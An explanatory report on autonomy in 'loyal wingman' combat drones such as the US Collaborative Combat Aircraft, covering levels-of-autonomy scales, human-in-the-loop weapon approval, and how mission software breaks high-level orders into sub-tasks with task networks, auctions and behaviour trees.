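# Levels of autonomy in military drones: what a loyal wingman can decide from high-level orders

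## What is a loyal wingman, and how does it differ from a remotely piloted drone?

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft that works with crewed aircraft and carries out tasks ordered by a human in the formation, in another aircraft or on the ground. The name comes from fighter aviation, where a wingman is the pilot who flies beside and slightly behind the leader and protects the leader. The main American effort is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, whose aircraft are also called CCAs. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes them as large jet-powered drones that could fly alongside crewed fighters, alone or in small groups. Australia, Turkey, China and several European countries have their own designs.

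A remotely piloted aircraft is one whose route and sensors a human crew directs continuously over a data link. The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven drone that the US Air Force has used for years, is an example. If a commander sends a Reaper to find out which ships are moving along a stretch of coast, a pilot and a sensor operator control it by satellite for the whole flight from a ground station, often on another continent. They choose each turn, point the camera and decide when to go back for a second look. Britain's Protector, a close relative of the Reaper, followed Russian ships around the English Channel for ten hours on its first British operational mission in October 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Egy korszak vége* (2026).

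The other way is for a fighter pilot to send a wingman one order, such as "survey this coast and report any ships", and go back to flying the fighter. An order that states a goal and limits but not the steps is called a high-level order. Software on the wingman has to work out the track, height and sensor settings, and when to report.

Both methods produce pictures of the same coast, but they differ in whether a crew or software works out the steps between the order and the pictures. The difference may not be visible from outside, because the same aircraft can be flown either way. In 2021 the Air Force's Skyborg project flew its autonomy software on an Avenger, a jet that General Atomics had developed as a remotely piloted aircraft. An Avenger steered by a crew is similar to a Reaper but faster, while one with suitable software and a pilot nearby giving orders can reasonably stand in for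 a loyal wingman.

### Why air forces want to stop steering

The first reason to give a wingman high-level orders instead of steering it remotely is that steering takes many people. A single round-the-clock remotely piloted patrol takes some 200 people, according to an estimate in an undated Air & Space Forces Magazine essay that argues for teaming autonomous aircraft with crewed ones. The saving per wingman would be smaller, because a continuous patrol needs several shifts, while a wingman flies a sortie and comes home. Wingmen will also still need mechanics, planners and people to study what the sensors collected. But high-level orders remove the need for a steering crew, and a force that wants hundreds of these aircraft flying beside its fighters could hardly find a crew for each.

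A remotely piloted drone also depends on its link to the crew. The aircraft sends its sensor data over a long distance, the crew looks at it and chooses an action, and the control signal travels back. Each step takes time, so the aircraft always responds to a situation that is slightly out of date. This delay matters little when a Reaper circles over a country with no air defences, but it matters a great deal in a fight between jets. An enemy can also jam the link, which leaves a Reaper with very little to fall back on, or intercept it. In 2009, as the same essay recounts, Iraqi insurgents tapped the feed from a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, and used it to follow the drone's operations.

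An air force could shorten the delay by moving remote pilots close to the fighting and replacing satellite links with direct radio. But the enemy can jam direct radio too, and the pilots in their ground station become a valuable target. A loyal wingman also uses a short radio link, but the human directing it flies in a fighter that would be going there anyway. Short orders need far less bandwidth than continuous steering, although a wingman on a reconnaissance task still has to send back what it finds.

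Putting the human in a fighter creates a third problem, the demand on the pilot's attention. A Reaper crew has only one aircraft to look after, whereas the pilot of a single-seat fighter would have to manage drones while flying, watching a radar, talking on the radio and trying not to be shot down. The Air Force plans to fit 142 of its F-22 fighters with tablet computers for controlling drones, and NextGen Defense reports that worry about workload in single-seat cockpits is pushing the service towards simpler or AI-assisted controls. Experience so far seems to have changed what pilots ask for. In *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026), Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of the Air Force's fighter purchases, recalls that the first pilots wanted to control every minute thing the drone did, but as they grew comfortable, their answer became "Nah, I don't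 need to see that." This is a programme manager's anecdote, not a measurement of workload, but it fits the reasoning behind the programme.

The Reaper's job is still necessary despite these reasons. A Protector can stay up for as long as forty hours, which makes it better suited to long surveillance than a fighter-like jet. The Air Force evidently agrees. Trevithick reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026) that it wants another 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9, in addition to its wingmen.

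### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

"Autonomous" covers two kinds of software on these aircraft. Flight autonomy takes off, flies, navigates and lands the aircraft safely. Mission autonomy chooses the smaller tasks needed to carry out the human's order, puts them in sequence, and passes commands to the flight software. In the coastal survey, flight autonomy holds the jet's altitude, keeps it within its speed and fuel limits, and keeps it out of forbidden airspace. Mission autonomy decides how many passes the coast needs and which comes first, when to switch between radar and camera, and whether a blurred shape is worth another look.

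An aircraft can have a lot of flight autonomy and almost no mission autonomy. For example, a drone may take off, follow a list of waypoints and land without anyone touching a control, but a human planned the whole mission beforehand.

The Air Force has kept flight software and mission software separate since the prototypes began flying. When the first prototype took off in 2025, the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* listed flight autonomy and mission system integration as separate things to evaluate. According to FlightGlobal (2026), mission software first flew in February 2026, when Collins Aerospace's Sidekick flew on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A. Other software does the physical flying on both aircraft. Both companies say their product would work on either jet, because the Air Force owns a common standard,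 the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, that every supplier must follow. In principle, the Air Force can therefore change how its wingmen behave without buying new aircraft.

Sources divide the two layers differently. The essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine counts route planning and formation flying as core flying functions. It puts sensor management, target identification and the ordering of tasks under "mission", and teamwork between aircraft in a separate category. Collins, however, told FlightGlobal in February that its mission software was starting with "aviating and navigating" and would move on to tactics. So a company's statement that its mission autonomy has flown does not by itself show how much of a mission the software ran.

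Flight autonomy is also unfinished. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, and the type resumed flying about six weeks later with a software fix.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role. A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve an action before it happens, "on the loop" if a person can watch the action and stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody is involved after activation.

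Weapon release is the standard case of a human in the loop. When a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a target that existed only as data, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stressed that humans kept oversight of the release. "Oversight" is looser than "approval", and the rules on weapons depend on such differences. The intention behind the wingman concept is clearer: the flight leader verifies and consents to any use of a weapon.

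A pilot who is "on the loop" follows what the wingman is doing and steps in if it goes wrong. In an October 2026 test, for example, an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A with broad tactical commands. Airforce Technology reports that software on the drone turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat, while the pilot did not control the individual movements.

The Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, can fly with the human out of the loop. When its link fails, it reverts to a stored routine, such as flying a triangle until fuel runs low and then returning to base. Nobody can change the routine until the link returns, and the routine itself is very simple. "Out of the loop" describes the human's role and doesn't measure what the software can do, though people often use it to mean "very advanced". Formal scales of autonomy try to capture both the human's role and the software's abilities.

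These labels apply to individual actions, and several can apply to one aircraft in a single flight, so there is usually no single answer to whether the aircraft has a human in the loop. For example, a wingman might fly its search pattern with the pilot on the loop, lose contact for ten minutes, and then wait for approval before firing.

### What the aircraft are for, and which ones exist

The proposed jobs fall into roughly four groups. A sensing wingman flies ahead of the crewed aircraft and sends back what its sensors find. General Atomics built the XQ-67A, the forerunner of the YFQ-42A, for an Air Force project of this kind. A jamming wingman drowns out enemy radars and radios from closer in than anyone would want to send a pilot. A decoy draws attention or fire, and Seck mentions wingmen that appear in swarms or on the flanks of crewed jets to confuse or overwhelm an enemy. A wingman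 can also carry weapons for use against aircraft or ground targets, giving a fighter pilot more missiles than the fighter itself can carry.

The first American software will do much less than this. According to FlightGlobal, it will initially cover air-to-air weapons and communication with crewed aircraft, including taking orders from pilots and sending back sensor data. Broader uses are to come with later generations. The one-line order to survey a coast is therefore a fair example of where the programme is heading, but it overstates what the first aircraft will do when they enter service.

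The main aircraft stood as follows at the end of November 2026:

- YFQ-42A Vengeance (General Atomics, United States): in production as the FQ-42A. It fired its first missile that month, from an internal weapons bay, as Rogoway reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026).
- YFQ-44A Fury (Anduril, United States): in production as the FQ-44A. It fired its first missile nearly six months before its rival, and the first aircraft from Anduril's Ohio factory left the line in July, according to Ryan (2026), in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*.
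- YFQ-48 Talon Blue (Northrop Grumman, United States): first flew on 3 October 2026 and is competing for the second round of the CCA programme.
- MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Boeing, Australia): flying since 2021, with entry into Australian service planned for 2028. It has fired an AIM-120, and the U.S. Air Force's *collaborative combat aircraft* news page records that American F-15EX fighters went to Japan in July 2026 to test teaming with one.
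- Kizilelma (Baykar, Turkey): has shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile.
- FH-97A (Aerospace Times Feihong, China): unveiled in 2022 as a companion for the J-20 fighter, with jamming, early warning and the absorbing of enemy fire among its intended jobs. It remains a concept or prototype, and public evidence of what it can do is thin.
- Brontanax (BAE Systems, United Kingdom): unveiled in July 2026, as Young reported in *UK’s BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with ‘Brontanax’* (2026), with flight tests planned for the second half of 2027.
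- Airbus Wingman (Germany and Spain as proposed users): shown as a full-size model in 2024. Airbus has paused development.

Many of the items on this list are missile shots because these are easy to announce and photograph. They show that an airframe can carry and release a weapon, but very little about mission autonomy, since a remotely piloted drone can fire a missile too.

### The American programme at the end of 2026

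On 17 June 2026 the Air Force chose both prototypes for production. The contracts cover the first three batches. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, Helfrich would not say how the service will divide those batches between the two companies. The price is classified, but Helfrich said it meets or beats the goal of a third of the cost of an F-35 fighter, or roughly $30 million per aircraft.

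At the time of the award, the Air Force planned to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it aimed for at least 500 by 2032, and eventually about 1,000. The fiscal 2027 request includes $996.5 million to buy CCAs, plus $150 million towards purchases in 2028. At $30 million each, the $996.5 million would buy 33 aircraft if all of it went on airframes, so reaching 500 by 2032 would require much bigger orders in later years.

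The Air Force is buying the mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies that may compete over six years, three of which (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) received money for a first six-month phase of development. After a second phase, the service expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides the combat capability its operators need. In late September Helfrich said the Air Force would soon narrow the field again, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. Both manufacturers are therefore building aircraft before the Air Force has chosen the software that will interpret a pilot's orders.

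## How are levels of autonomy measured?

An air force choosing between rival mission software needs to compare how much each product can do without help, and "highly autonomous" is too vague for that. The Pentagon usually classes drones by size and operating altitude, which doesn't measure autonomy either.

Engineers have proposed scales of autonomy since the 1970s. Several end at 10, but they are not interchangeable because they measure different things. A 5 on one scale means that a human approves each action, while a 5 on another means that several aircraft coordinate with each other.

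### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The oldest well-known scale comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could divide the control of remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. In an experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the same period, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, then save the routine and run it later with one button. The operator no longer controlled each movement but could still stop the arm. The scale's ten levels describe arrangements like this one, between manual and automatic control.

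Each level is a way for a human and a computer to split one decision. In the wording that most people now use, which dates from 2000, they run roughly as follows:

1. The human does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
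6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the human only if its program selects the event for reporting.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

Up to level 5, the human is in the loop, because nothing happens until the human chooses. Level 6 is the clearest case of a human on the loop. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the human learns afterwards.

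The scale does not measure how difficult a decision is. A thermostat would score about 8 because it turns the heating on without human approval and displays the temperature for anyone who checks.

### Rating each function separately

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a fighter's radar warning receiver would rate high on the first two functions because it detects an enemy radar and identifies its type, but low on the other two because it leaves the pilot to choose a response and carry it out.

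The ratings were meant to help designers choose a level of automation for each function. The designer picks a provisional level and considers how it would affect the human's performance, such as the pilot's workload or grasp of the situation. Then the designer checks how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. On this reasoning, a wingman might point its own sensors with almost no supervision but have very little freedom to choose targets.

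*Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a prototype station for controlling several drones, with separate levels of autonomy for four of the operator's jobs: allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. The prototype was a test bed for different methods of adapting those levels.

### Scales for uncrewed vehicles

Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory published a scale specifically for uncrewed aircraft in 2002. His Autonomous Control Levels rank aircraft by what they can cope with. At level 0 the aircraft is remotely piloted, at level 1 it can carry out a preplanned mission, and at level 2 it can accept changes to that mission. At levels 3 and 4 it can respond to faults and unexpected events in flight. Several aircraft coordinate at level 5 and cooperate at level 6. At levels 7 to 9 they understand more and more of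 the whole battle, and at level 10 they are fully autonomous.

Clough also distinguished "automatic" from "autonomous". An autopilot is automatic because it follows its plan exactly as programmed, while an autonomous guidance system can choose an action without outside direction.

A difficulty with this scale is that it combines two abilities, coping with problems and cooperating with other aircraft. An aircraft that handles every fault and surprise very well but works alone would seem to stop at level 4, while a group of much simpler drones that share out a search might reach level 5. NASA planners working on high-altitude, long-endurance aircraft for science also found the levels too numerous and too nuanced for their missions.

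American agencies already had other autonomy scales when Clough's appeared. According to the US standards institute NIST, people from the armed services and three civilian departments compared Clough's levels with an Army Science Board scale and others at the first meeting of the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) group. The resulting framework, described in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), scores a vehicle on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment, and its independence from humans. Each of these three axes has its own metrics. For a very difficult environment, NIST lists abilities such as making a highly detailed map, adapting to extreme terrain and climate, and working without a communications link to the operator.

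The group still wanted a single number. According to a draft NIST workshop report, the group planned to score the metrics on all three axes, summarise the scores, write a definition for each level from the summary, and give each level a short label. It would define the lowest and highest levels first and then look for the middle, level 5.

The overall level leaves out much of the detail in the three scores. A robot that crosses a minefield under close supervision and one that crosses an empty car park alone could get similar overall levels despite very different scores on the three axes. An aircraft's score also depends on where it flies. The same wingman with the same software would score differently over a calm, friendly sea than off a defended coast with jammers. This is arguably correct, but it means that a buyer learns little from an ALFUS level without a stated mission and place.

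The most familiar scale is probably the one for cars. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, a research group on air power, considers it a good starting point for aircraft. At levels 0 to 2 a human drives or must supervise, even with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control switched on. At levels 3 and 4 the car drives in most situations and the human sometimes takes over. A car's main task is driving, but a wingman also points sensors and perhaps fires weapons, so it could be at level 4 for flying and level 1 for another task.

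### Why NATO's levels are about something else

The five levels in STANAG 4586, a NATO standardisation agreement, are levels of interoperability, though people often quote them as levels of autonomy. They describe how much of a drone a particular unit may use. According to NATO, the agreement exists so that the allies can share drones and the information that drones collect. It specifies the interfaces and message formats that make this possible.

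At level 1 the unit receives the drone's data through somebody else, and at level 2 it receives the data directly. Level 3 adds control of the sensors or other payload, level 4 adds control of the aircraft except for launch and recovery, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. Levels 3 to 5 assume that the unit operating the drone or its payload is not the unit responsible for it.

These levels don't depend on how capable the drone's software is. A frigate's crew who borrow a drone and steer it turn by turn have level 4 control, even though the aircraft may have no mission autonomy. They are at level 1 or 2 if they only receive pictures from a wingman that planned its own search.

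### One sortie on four scales

Suppose a fighter pilot sends one wingman to search a stretch of defended coast for air-defence radars. The pilot sets the area, a time limit and a rule that the wingman may not fire without permission. The wingman plans its route, flies around bad weather and tells the pilot which way it is going. It chooses its search tracks and sensor settings, which the pilot can view but normally doesn't. It discards signals that its software classes as harmless, reports one as a probable radar, proposes a missile shot and waits. The pilot checks the identification and approves or refuses the shot.

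The scores below are estimates made by applying the level descriptions to this imaginary aircraft. Another scorer could reasonably set some of them one level higher or lower.

| Part of the sortie | Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | Parasuraman and colleagues (gather / analyse / decide / act) | Clough (0–10) | ALFUS axes (mission / environment / independence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the area | 7: acts, then tells the pilot | high / high / high / high | 4 | low / medium / high |
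| Search the area | 8: gives details if the pilot asks | high / high / high / high | 4 | medium / high / high |
| Report a contact | 9: software selects what the pilot hears about | high / medium / high / high | 4 | medium / high / high |
| Wait for permission to fire | 5: acts if the pilot approves | high / medium / medium / high | 4 | high / high / low |

Reporting scores highest on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, though it sounds like the most harmless part of the sortie, because the pilot never learns about the signals that the wingman discarded. Use of the weapon scores lowest. The average of the four scores is about 7, which describes the flight to the area fairly well but hides the fact that the wingman filters signals and that the shot needs approval.

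Clough's score stays at 4 because it measures what the aircraft can do, and the need for permission is only a rule. If the air force removed the rule, the aircraft would still score 4, even though it could then fire without the pilot's approval. If three more wingmen joined and the group divided the coast among themselves, the score would rise to 5 or 6, even with the pilot still approving every shot.

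Rating each function separately describes the moment before firing better. The pilot takes part in the analysis and the decision, but the wingman still gathers the information and would carry out the launch as automatically as it flew the route. On NATO's scale, a pilot from another unit would have level 4 control throughout, with ground crew handling take-off and landing. The level would be the same if that pilot steered the wingman by hand all the way.

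### The case for dropping levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. The Board, which independently advises the US defence secretary, had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and concluded that they were of little help to designers.

It mainly argues that a mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time, and that human and computer can divide the work differently for each. An aircraft can therefore be at several levels at once, as in the sortie above. Assigning one level to a whole class of aircraft for a whole mission is a mistake, even if someone calculates that level carefully.

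The Board objected to planners who treated Sheridan's levels as successive goals for each new system to reach. It did not blame Sheridan, whose levels it regarded as a way to describe the state of a human and a machine at a given moment. In its view, programmes that aim for a particular level add computer functions for their own sake and neglect what the human and the machine have to achieve together. The resulting systems are brittle, working well in the conditions their designers expected but badly in others, and the armed forces then need extra people to compensate.

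Drone patrols were one of its examples of the extra staff. The original plan was for 20 reconnaissance orbits (standing patrols). Demand grew to 85, around the clock, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol. Growing demand explains part of this, so the example is better evidence of poor planning than of harm from autonomy scales.

The Board also thought that defining levels of autonomy adds to the fear of machines acting without control, because it presents autonomy as a "black box" inside the vehicle and encourages commanders to see the computer as an opponent instead of a partner. The Board responded to this fear by saying that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

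It proposed that designers, instead of assigning levels, state explicitly which functions belong to the human and which to the computer. They should do this for each rank involved, because the operator of one drone and the commander of the whole mission have different work to delegate, and for each phase of the mission, because an arrangement that suits take-off may not suit the search. They should also examine five trade-offs, such as whether software that finds the best plan for expected conditions can still adapt to surprises.

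The Board advised the services to separate autonomy software from the aircraft, and in the current American programme the Air Force buys its mission autonomy that way. But the Board also warned against treating the vehicle's own autonomy as fundamentally different from mission autonomy. It said that the same programming and testing methods serve both, and that developing them separately duplicates work and produces incompatible software. The Air Force's common software standard is presumably meant to reduce the risk of incompatibility.

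Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, also called levels of autonomy unsound for aviation. By then, aviation had several competing scales but still no agreed definition of autonomy.

### What buyers, testers and lawyers need

Some people still need a scale or something like it. A buyer can't simply ask for "good collaboration between human and machine" in a contract. Testers need a claim that a test flight could disprove, and lawyers need to know which side of a line a weapon falls on. The Board itself complained that testers had few metrics for autonomy. In 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine discussed the Board's study and suggested that uniformed Air Force evaluators might impose some discipline on autonomous systems. It also pointed to the Air Force laboratory's 2002 attempt at metrics.

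A single level for the aircraft doesn't meet these needs very well. A contract could require a wingman to find nine out of ten radars in a given area within half an hour, with no more than two questions to the pilot. Testers could check each of these requirements without agreeing on whether they amount to level 4 or level 6. The lawyers' line, in US policy, depends on whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further human action, not on how well the aircraft navigates. Levels are still useful as shorthand for differences between aircraft, such as whether they follow waypoints or replan in flight, though a sentence conveys this about as well as a number.

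The Air Force's public statements on the CCA prototypes have also tended to describe autonomy separately for flying, mission systems and missile release. These descriptions are less precise than a scale, but they avoid giving flying and missile release the same label.

In *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, which the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored, Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) describe autonomy as a continuous scale and argue that designers should build pieces of it into every part of a machine, just as the power system reaches every part. The three had defined levels of autonomy for spacecraft in earlier work, so they are not opposed to levels on principle. Their subject is satellites, which are only loosely comparable to wingmen. But if a wingman's autonomy were also spread across dozens of parts, from the engine controls to the target recognition, it would be hard to say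 which of them a single number described.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one kind of military software often doesn't apply to another, so people should name the particular system and its purpose. They add that whether using a system is permissible usually depends more on the context and the limits on its use than on the system itself. On this view, even an accurate score for a wingman's software would leave out much of what a commander or a lawyer wants to know.

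### Who decides, when, and within what limits

The measure used from here on takes one decision at a time and asks who makes it, when, and within what limits. Applied to the sortie along the coast, with some plausible limits filled in, it looks like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | When | Within what limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search | Pilot | When giving the order | The wider mission plan |
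| Which route to fly | Wingman's software | At the start, and again if the weather changes | Fuel, time and forbidden airspace |
| Which signals to report | Wingman's software | During the search | Reporting rules that engineers and planners set beforehand |
| Whether the contact is an enemy radar | Pilot, after a suggestion from the software | After the report | The evidence that the wingman sends back |
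| Whether to fire | Pilot | After the identification | One shot at that contact |
| What to do if the radio fails | Mission planner | Before take-off | A stored routine |

How much a wingman can decide also depends on the limits set for it. A wingman that may choose any route inside a narrow corridor has much less to decide than one that may choose any route across a whole country, yet both would rate 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale if they act and then tell the pilot.

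The timing of a decision matters most in the last row. A human planner decides what the wingman will do if the radio fails, so in one sense the decision is human, but the planner makes it hours earlier, without knowing what the wingman will find.

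## How does a drone turn a high-level order into sub-tasks?

Suppose a fighter pilot tells two wingmen to "hold this patrol station and report aircraft that enter". A patrol station is a block of sky that aircraft occupy for a while. The order doesn't specify the route, the radar settings, which wingman covers which part of the block, or when to go home for fuel. Mission autonomy has to fill these gaps by breaking the order into a sequence of sub-tasks that the aircraft can execute, such as flying one leg of the patrol. This process is called task decomposition.

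The companies that write mission autonomy for the CCA programme have not published how their products turn an order into sub-tasks. Robotics researchers have published methods for every step, from reading the order to changing the plan in flight, and the patrol example below uses those methods. Its details and numbers are invented, and a real wingman may merge some steps or take them in a different sequence.

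### Reading the order

The software first needs the order as a record with fixed fields:

| Field | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Detect aircraft that enter and report them | The pilot's order |
| Area | A block of sky 60 km by 30 km | A box that the pilot draws on a tablet |
| Time | Until relieved, or until fuel reaches the reserve | A default in the mission plan |
| Limits | Radar allowed, no weapons, no flight over a neighbouring country | The mission plan |

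The pilot gives only the goal and the area. Planners set the rest before take-off, and the pilot relies on their choices when giving such a short order. Even the instruction to "report" needs a rule about airliners and friendly fighters, because without one a wingman over a busy sea would interrupt the pilot every few minutes.

When a pilot picks the task from a menu, the software has little to interpret, but the tablet and the wingman still need a common message format. The US government owns one, the Universal Command and Control Interface. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), on the Air Force's portal for such standards, describes it as a set of common messages for running missions across different vehicles, sensors and software. Version 2.5 came out in January 2026.

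### Breaking it down with a hierarchical task network

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning is a well-established way to break an order into sub-tasks. It separates primitive tasks, which the aircraft can execute directly, from compound tasks, which must be broken down first. Engineers write rules, called methods, for replacing a compound task with smaller ones. Each method has preconditions, which must be true before the planner may use it.

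*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) writes a planning problem as P = (Σ, s₀, T). Σ contains the available actions and methods, s₀ is the situation at the start, and T is the list of tasks to perform. The planner takes a compound task from T, finds the methods for it, discards those whose preconditions are false, and puts the sub-tasks of a remaining method in its place. It repeats this until only primitive tasks are left. If it reaches a dead end, it can go back and try another method. For the patrol, the result might be:

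- Hold station and report (compound)
  - Reach the station (compound; method "detour", because a hostile radar covers the direct route)
    - Plan a route around the radar (primitive)
    - Fly the route (primitive)
  - Watch the station (compound; method "radar watch", because the limits allow radar)
    - Watch the north sector (primitive)
    - Watch the centre sector (primitive)
    - Watch the south sector (primitive)
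    - Report aircraft that enter (primitive)
  - Leave the station (compound; method "return to base", because no tanker is free)
    - Tell the pilot (primitive)
    - Fly home (primitive)

*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) explains that a method may leave the order of the sub-tasks partly open, so the wingmen can watch all the sectors and send reports at the same time.

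If the limits had forbidden radar, the precondition of "radar watch" would be false and the planner would look for another method, such as a passive watch with an infrared sensor. An engineer wrote both methods and the rule for choosing between them, although the switch might look like initiative to the pilot, who never mentioned infrared. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) describes the tree of tasks as encoding standard operating procedures, and the planner has only these to work with. If radar is forbidden and the infrared sensor is broken, the planner has no method left and produces no plan, even if the wingman could still do something useful.

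The advantage of a task tree is that people can read it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, argues that people must be able to assess the software's inputs and outputs intuitively. A pilot who wonders why a wingman took a longer route can trace the "fly the route" task up the tree to the hostile radar.

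### Dividing the work by auction

The two wingmen can divide the plan's three sectors through an auction, in which each aircraft's software scores how well it could do each sub-task and sends the score to the others as a bid. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm for this purpose in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) still uses it as a standard baseline for new methods.

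The algorithm alternates between two phases. First, each aircraft builds a bundle of sub-tasks, repeatedly adding the one with the highest score among those where its score beats every bid it knows of. Then the aircraft exchange bids, and the highest bidder keeps each sub-task. An aircraft that loses a sub-task also gives up the sub-tasks it added later, because it scored them assuming it would do the lost one.

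Suppose each wingman may take at most two sectors, and the scores combine the quality of its radar view with the fuel it would use:

| Sector | A's score as first choice | A's score after centre | B's score as first choice | B's score after centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Centre | 9 | – | 10 | – |
| South | 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

Wingman A bids 9 for the centre and then 6 for the north. Wingman B bids 10 for the centre and then 5 for the south. When they exchange bids, B wins the centre, so A drops both the centre and the north. A then bids again for the north, which is now worth 7 because A no longer has to cover the centre as well. Adding the south would score A only 1, less than B's 5. A therefore watches the north while B watches the centre and south, for a total score of 22.

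A better split would give A the centre and north and B only the south, for a total of 9 + 6 + 8 = 23. The auction missed it because B chose its highest-scoring sector first. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, the bidding settles on a conflict-free assignment of a guaranteed minimum quality, but they did not claim that it always finds the best one. They also showed that the method still works when the aircraft have different information about the situation or when the radio network between them changes. With two wingmen and three sectors, one computer could compare all six permitted assignments. Auctions make more sense for larger groups with no reliable link to a central planner.

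The main assumption about the scores is that a sub-task never becomes more valuable because an aircraft already has another one. This can fail. One wingman that covers both the centre and the south could follow an intruder across the boundary, so the two sub-tasks may be worth more together than their separate scores add up to. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) addresses a similar problem with satellites by adjusting the scores so that the bidders still reach agreement. Even then, the algorithm's stopping condition took too much computing time to meet the scheduling deadline. The grouping algorithm from 2026 has aircraft bid on groups of neighbouring tasks instead of single tasks. *Dynamic Decentralized 3D Urban Coverage and Patrol with UAVs* (2024), by contrast, allowed each drone patrolling a city only one task, to stop the drones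 moving from building to building.

### Planning the route

Each wingman now needs a path to its sector that it can fly within its fuel and turning limits and that avoids forbidden airspace. It then needs a racetrack, a long oval that keeps the radar pointed the right way for most of each lap. Planning these is mostly geometry and resembles the calculation for surveying an area on the ground.

Turning an order into sub-tasks becomes harder when the threats move. Sharma, Sinha and Weintraub (2026), in *Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)*, simulated three aircraft crossing a corridor that two hostile interceptors patrolled. At every time step, the software on each aircraft tests 72 headings to find how close an interceptor is to being able to catch the aircraft. It then steers in a direction that combines progress towards the goal with a safer position. The human designers had given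 the aircraft their roles (primary, escort and decoy) and separate routes, so the aircraft did not need an auction or any communication.

In this simulation, a lone aircraft had a 72 per cent chance of getting through. If three aircraft each have that chance independently, the probability that at least one arrives is 1 − (1 − 0.72)³, or about 98 per cent. By this measure, the mission succeeds even if only the decoy arrives and the pilot never receives the primary aircraft's radar picture. The result is better evidence for sending several aircraft than for clever steering.

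### Carrying out the plan with a behaviour tree

The planner can't know when aircraft will enter the station, or how many, so the software that carries out the plan has to react to events. Behaviour trees, which have a history in computer games, are a common way to organise this software. The bibliography of Colledanchise and Ögren's *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) includes an account of the software in the game Halo 2, and *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) also lists work on missions for uncrewed aircraft.

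The software runs through the tree from the top many times a second. At the ends of the branches are conditions, such as "is fuel down to the reserve?", and actions, such as "fly home". Each returns success, failure or "still running" to the node above it. A sequence node goes through its branches in order and stops if one fails. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running. A parallel node runs several at once. A simple tree for one wingman's patrol would be:

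- Fallback
  - Sequence: is fuel down to the reserve? → tell the pilot → fly home
  - Parallel
    - Fly the racetrack
    - Sequence: is there an unreported aircraft in the sector? → identify it → send a report

Most of the time fuel is above the reserve, so the fuel condition fails and the fallback node moves on to the patrol. The wingman flies its racetrack, and the reporting branch does nothing until an aircraft appears. When fuel drops to the reserve, the next run through the tree starts the flight home, whatever the wingman was doing, so the programmer doesn't have to add a fuel check to every action.

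The order of the branches also sets priorities. In this tree, a wingman that is halfway through identifying an intruder will break off and go home if fuel runs low, because an engineer put the fuel branch first. That order is probably right, but the pilot may never have seen the tree.

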